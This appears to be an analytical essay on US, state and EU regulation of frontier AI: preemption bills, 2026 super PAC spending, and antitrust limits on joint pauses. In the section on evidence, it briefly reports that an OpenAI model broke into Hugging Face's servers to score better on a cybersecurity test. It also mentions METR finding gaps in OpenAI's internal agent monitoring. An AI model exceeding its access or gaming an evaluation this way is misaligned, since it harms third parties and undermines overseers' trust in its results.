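A large training run is also hard to hide. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. To reach the threshold in three months, a company would need about 32,000 H100s, in a building that uses tens of megawatts of electricity.

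Legislators use the same reasoning. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended a bill on frontier models by saying it covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### Open models, private power and capture

The most damaging objection is that other developers catch up quickly. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anybody can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge. Just Security cites an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that these models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Developers catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

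Goldstein and Salib expect fast followers to persist. Each further gain in ability takes several times more computing than the last, while better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level. The best model is therefore extremely expensive to build, but matching it six months later is cheap. Their argument that this keeps AI from heading for monopoly is fairly convincing, but it also means a regulator would struggle to contain a dangerous ability inside three companies. A rule that binds only those three would delay its spread by about half a year. That could be enough time to repair software flaws that a new model can find, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat. 3M's decision to stop making PFOA had a similar weakness, since DuPont began making the chemical itself.

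Brookings cites research in which closed models took about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. A few companies therefore still account for most of the danger from ordinary use by millions of people, but someone intent on misuse needs to download an open model only once.

Another objection is that a few companies would gain power that nobody gave them. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a customer seemed to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety improves when many researchers can find mistakes, and that universities can no longer afford to work at the frontier. These are good reasons not to leave safety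 to the companies' judgment. They are weaker objections to a public law that happens to bind only a few companies, although officials who rely on those companies may come to protect them.

That last possibility is regulatory capture. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, warns in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that an "incredibly small group" of companies, executives and investors is buying influence over the rules that will govern it. The report treats the industry as largely one interest, which is hard to reconcile with how the companies have behaved.

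### State and European rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. That July seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, among other things, and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for safety work. None of this bound anyone. When legislators began writing actual rules, the companies divided:

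| Measure | Supported or accepted it | Opposed it or sought changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Anthropic, guardedly, after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
| California's SB 53 (2025, law) | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta |
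| New York's RAISE Act (2025, law) | Anthropic and OpenAI, once amended | Leading the Future, a group funded by technology investors |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the American measures. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged to the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August 2024 legislators dropped a proposed state agency and most of the state's power to bring lawsuits before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. By the definitions used for the older industries, Anthropic helped weaken the bill and then helped enable it.

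Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Advocates of concentration say it helps regulation because a rule can target a few big companies, but Newsom gave that narrow targeting as a reason for his veto.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of danger. The law does not require audits or create new liability for harm, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, noting that the leading companies already did much of what it requires. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies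 as already compliant if they followed the European code or a federal testing agreement.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after changes that brought it close to SB 53. The signed law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident.

The European code spells out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign the code. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and calls for risk assessments and outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

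Over these two years most of the companies came to accept disclosure rules, and American legislators gave up on audits and liability. It is hard to tell how much the companies changed their positions and how much the rules came closer to what they wanted, but the changes to the rules are easier to document.

### The push for one national law

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

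The argument for preemption is stronger for AI than for most products, because a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily train a different one for Ohio. But preemption also removes the threat of stricter rules, which is why the cigarette companies accepted the warning label of 1965.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise offered in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they judge and manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion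 of damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still enforcing the standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum.

By late November 2026 Congress had several proposals and no law. These three cover the most ground:

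| Proposal | Duties and powers | State laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan | Public risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | Would override those on AI development for three years | Introduced 23 July; short of support in September |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; federal power to block unsafe models | Would override them | No public text in mid-September; talks stalled by the end of that month |
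| SAFE AI Act, by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Safety frameworks, outside checks, incident reports, fines, emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Could go further than the federal law | Outline released 19 November; bill text still to come |

Other bills are narrower. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a "kill switch" in powerful models.

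The House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling", the opposite of Carson's complaint (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, release from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). On the day of that release, Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides started a House caucus on AI safety (*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

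At this stage, political leaders were a bigger obstacle than the companies. Trump called the danger a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). By then, the companies' leaders were asking for more government involvement than the president would consider. This does not fit a simple account of regulatory capture, though the $180 million counted by the Campaign Legal Center may have helped elect people who share the president's view.

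### Two networks in the 2026 elections

The industry's political money went to two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) describes both. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

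According to Gage's summary in *The AI factions* (2026), Leading the Future publicly argues that AI will bring abundance and that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. Public First's supporters say advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading developers need binding rules now.

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose the act.

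In November Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent $4.8 million. Most of its wins were in safe seats. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage cautions that Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that year, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing. Because Public First's results split largely by party, the swing probably mattered more than the money.

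Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reaches a similar verdict on the competitive races, where most of the two industries' money backed losers. The published totals look contradictory because they count different things:

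| Total | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Money that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups spent it |
| $250 million | White | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
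| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | Spending that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the election regulator by 6 November |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two main networks, in primaries only |

White attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency, leaving roughly $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million on Tech Influence Watch. Late or missing filings account for part of the gap between $79 million and $72.3 million. In South Carolina alone, official records showed $3.2 million of the $4.8 million the press reported. For the Bores race, Sledge counts $21.3 million, while Stan's two figures total about $23 million. Spending by allied groups may explain the difference. These totals exclude state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs.

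The side that wanted stronger rules spent more. Of the $72.3 million, $44.4 million came from groups labeled "pro-safety" in Transformer's tracker and $27.9 million from groups labeled "pro-innovation". The pro-safety total includes groups funded by teachers' unions and technology workers who want to curb the industry's power more generally. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that the money not go to elections, so most of it should not appear in these sums, though a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigns.

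### Which of the six conditions hold

AI companies' interests differ from one another more than cigarette companies' did before 1996. A split like this gives officials an ally with inside knowledge, as Anthropic has been in California. But both sides have money, and in the Bores race their spending mostly offset each other's.

Critics who say safety rules protect incumbents are claiming that large companies can profit from the rules. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, they would take 2 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1 percent from one with $10 billion. Without a threshold, the rule would hurt newcomers most. SB 53 and the Obernolte–Trahan draft avoid this by starting at $500 million in revenue, so the costs fall on the leading companies and not on a challenger with $100 million in revenue.

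The charge is stronger against rules that a developer of open-weight models could not meet however much it spent. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't shut it down or monitor how they use it. Requiring a kill switch or imposing a strict duty of care would therefore favour closed models like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, while disclosure rules do not.

The identity of the donors also weakens the charge that safety rules protect incumbents. Sledge notes that OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future. If the rules protected incumbents, they would protect OpenAI. These donors either do not believe the charge applies to OpenAI or expect the rules to hurt the company more than they protect it.

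Anthropic can gain a little from rules that match what it already does, because competitors could no longer save money by skipping the same precautions. That is a much weaker motive than DuPont had with CFCs. No developer has a safe model that would sell for seven times the price of a dangerous one, and a developer that slows down loses sales.

The share of a company's revenue that comes from AI is a poor predictor of its position on regulation. AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business, yet Anthropic has supported more rules than any other developer. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has been among the most resistant. DuPont's defence of lead additives had already cast doubt on the idea that companies accept regulation more readily when the product is a small part of their revenue.

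AI companies that had ignored federal regulation began to ask for it when they faced separate rules in California and New York, which would be worse for them. Even a temporary override of state laws would remove much of this pressure to support federal regulation, and Trump's opposition means that little pressure comes from Washington.

Anyone can check whether a company has complied on paper by publishing a safety plan, but it is much harder to check whether its engineers follow the plan.

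### Who controls the evidence on risk

Outsiders can test any model that a company sells, so they have far more independent evidence than anyone had about leaded gasoline. But the most capable models first appear inside companies, where outsiders cannot test them, and the public depends on disclosure laws, invited testers and employees for information about them.

AI companies have been more open about the dangers of their products than DuPont was about PFOA. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. The incident became public within weeks at most, and Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many developers also publicly warn that their products may be dangerous, which no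 cigarette company did before Liggett.

Still, the companies usually decide who examines their systems and for how long. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. Two researchers had worked for three weeks with deep access, which OpenAI could have refused. In September, the Senate negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests under their bill.

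On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

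Nobody outside the company can yet tell which of these accounts is right. A company may fairly limit what its staff share with outsiders, and METR's report still came out later that month. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which would matter even if the company were right about the rules. SB 53 mainly protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, so it may not cover conversations with an outside evaluator.

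The Frontier Model Forum resembles the tobacco industry's joint research body in that competitors fund it together. But it has no comparable control over research in its field, and Just Security describes its work mostly as sharing information among members. The six listed members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX's AI business is not a member.

### Competition law and agreements to slow down

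A developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others and may change very little. In mid-2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. That would require an agreement between rivals, which is suspect under American competition law.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains why antitrust law makes a joint pause difficult. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court weighs the benefits, a safety argument may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition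 would make buildings dangerous.

The legal risk of a pause is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, and highest if the companies sign a formal pact. In between, each could make a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would test models and order a pause when one failed. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend but still exposed, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

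On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California under antitrust law. They argue that the agreement will make their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation. The complaint also relies on a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged the pressure not to slow alone, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Matching public statements are not necessarily a contract, so the plaintiffs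 may struggle to prove one.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one to begin. His answer raises the question of how much of the companies' hesitation is due to antitrust law. Just Security calls antitrust fear a central factor but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may matter too. Its authors helped develop the bill they recommend, so they have reason to stress the legal obstacle. In 2023 an open letter asked all developers to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow.

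There is better evidence that antitrust law hinders smaller kinds of cooperation. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognise distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Lawfare suggests they may have feared that work on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and had not replaced it by summer 2026.

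A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or agree to delay a model because of them. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Congress passed similar protections for cybersecurity in 2015.

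The safeguards exist because a slowdown can also be profitable. Developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a joint pause would let them all save money without losing customers, as the ban on television advertising did for cigarette companies. The carmakers who agreed to hold back pollution controls also described their meetings as work in the public interest. A company that saves billions of dollars from a delay will find it hard to prove that safety was its only purpose. Felstead would prefer a statute requiring developers to stop at a defined level of danger, which would avoid this problem because they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.
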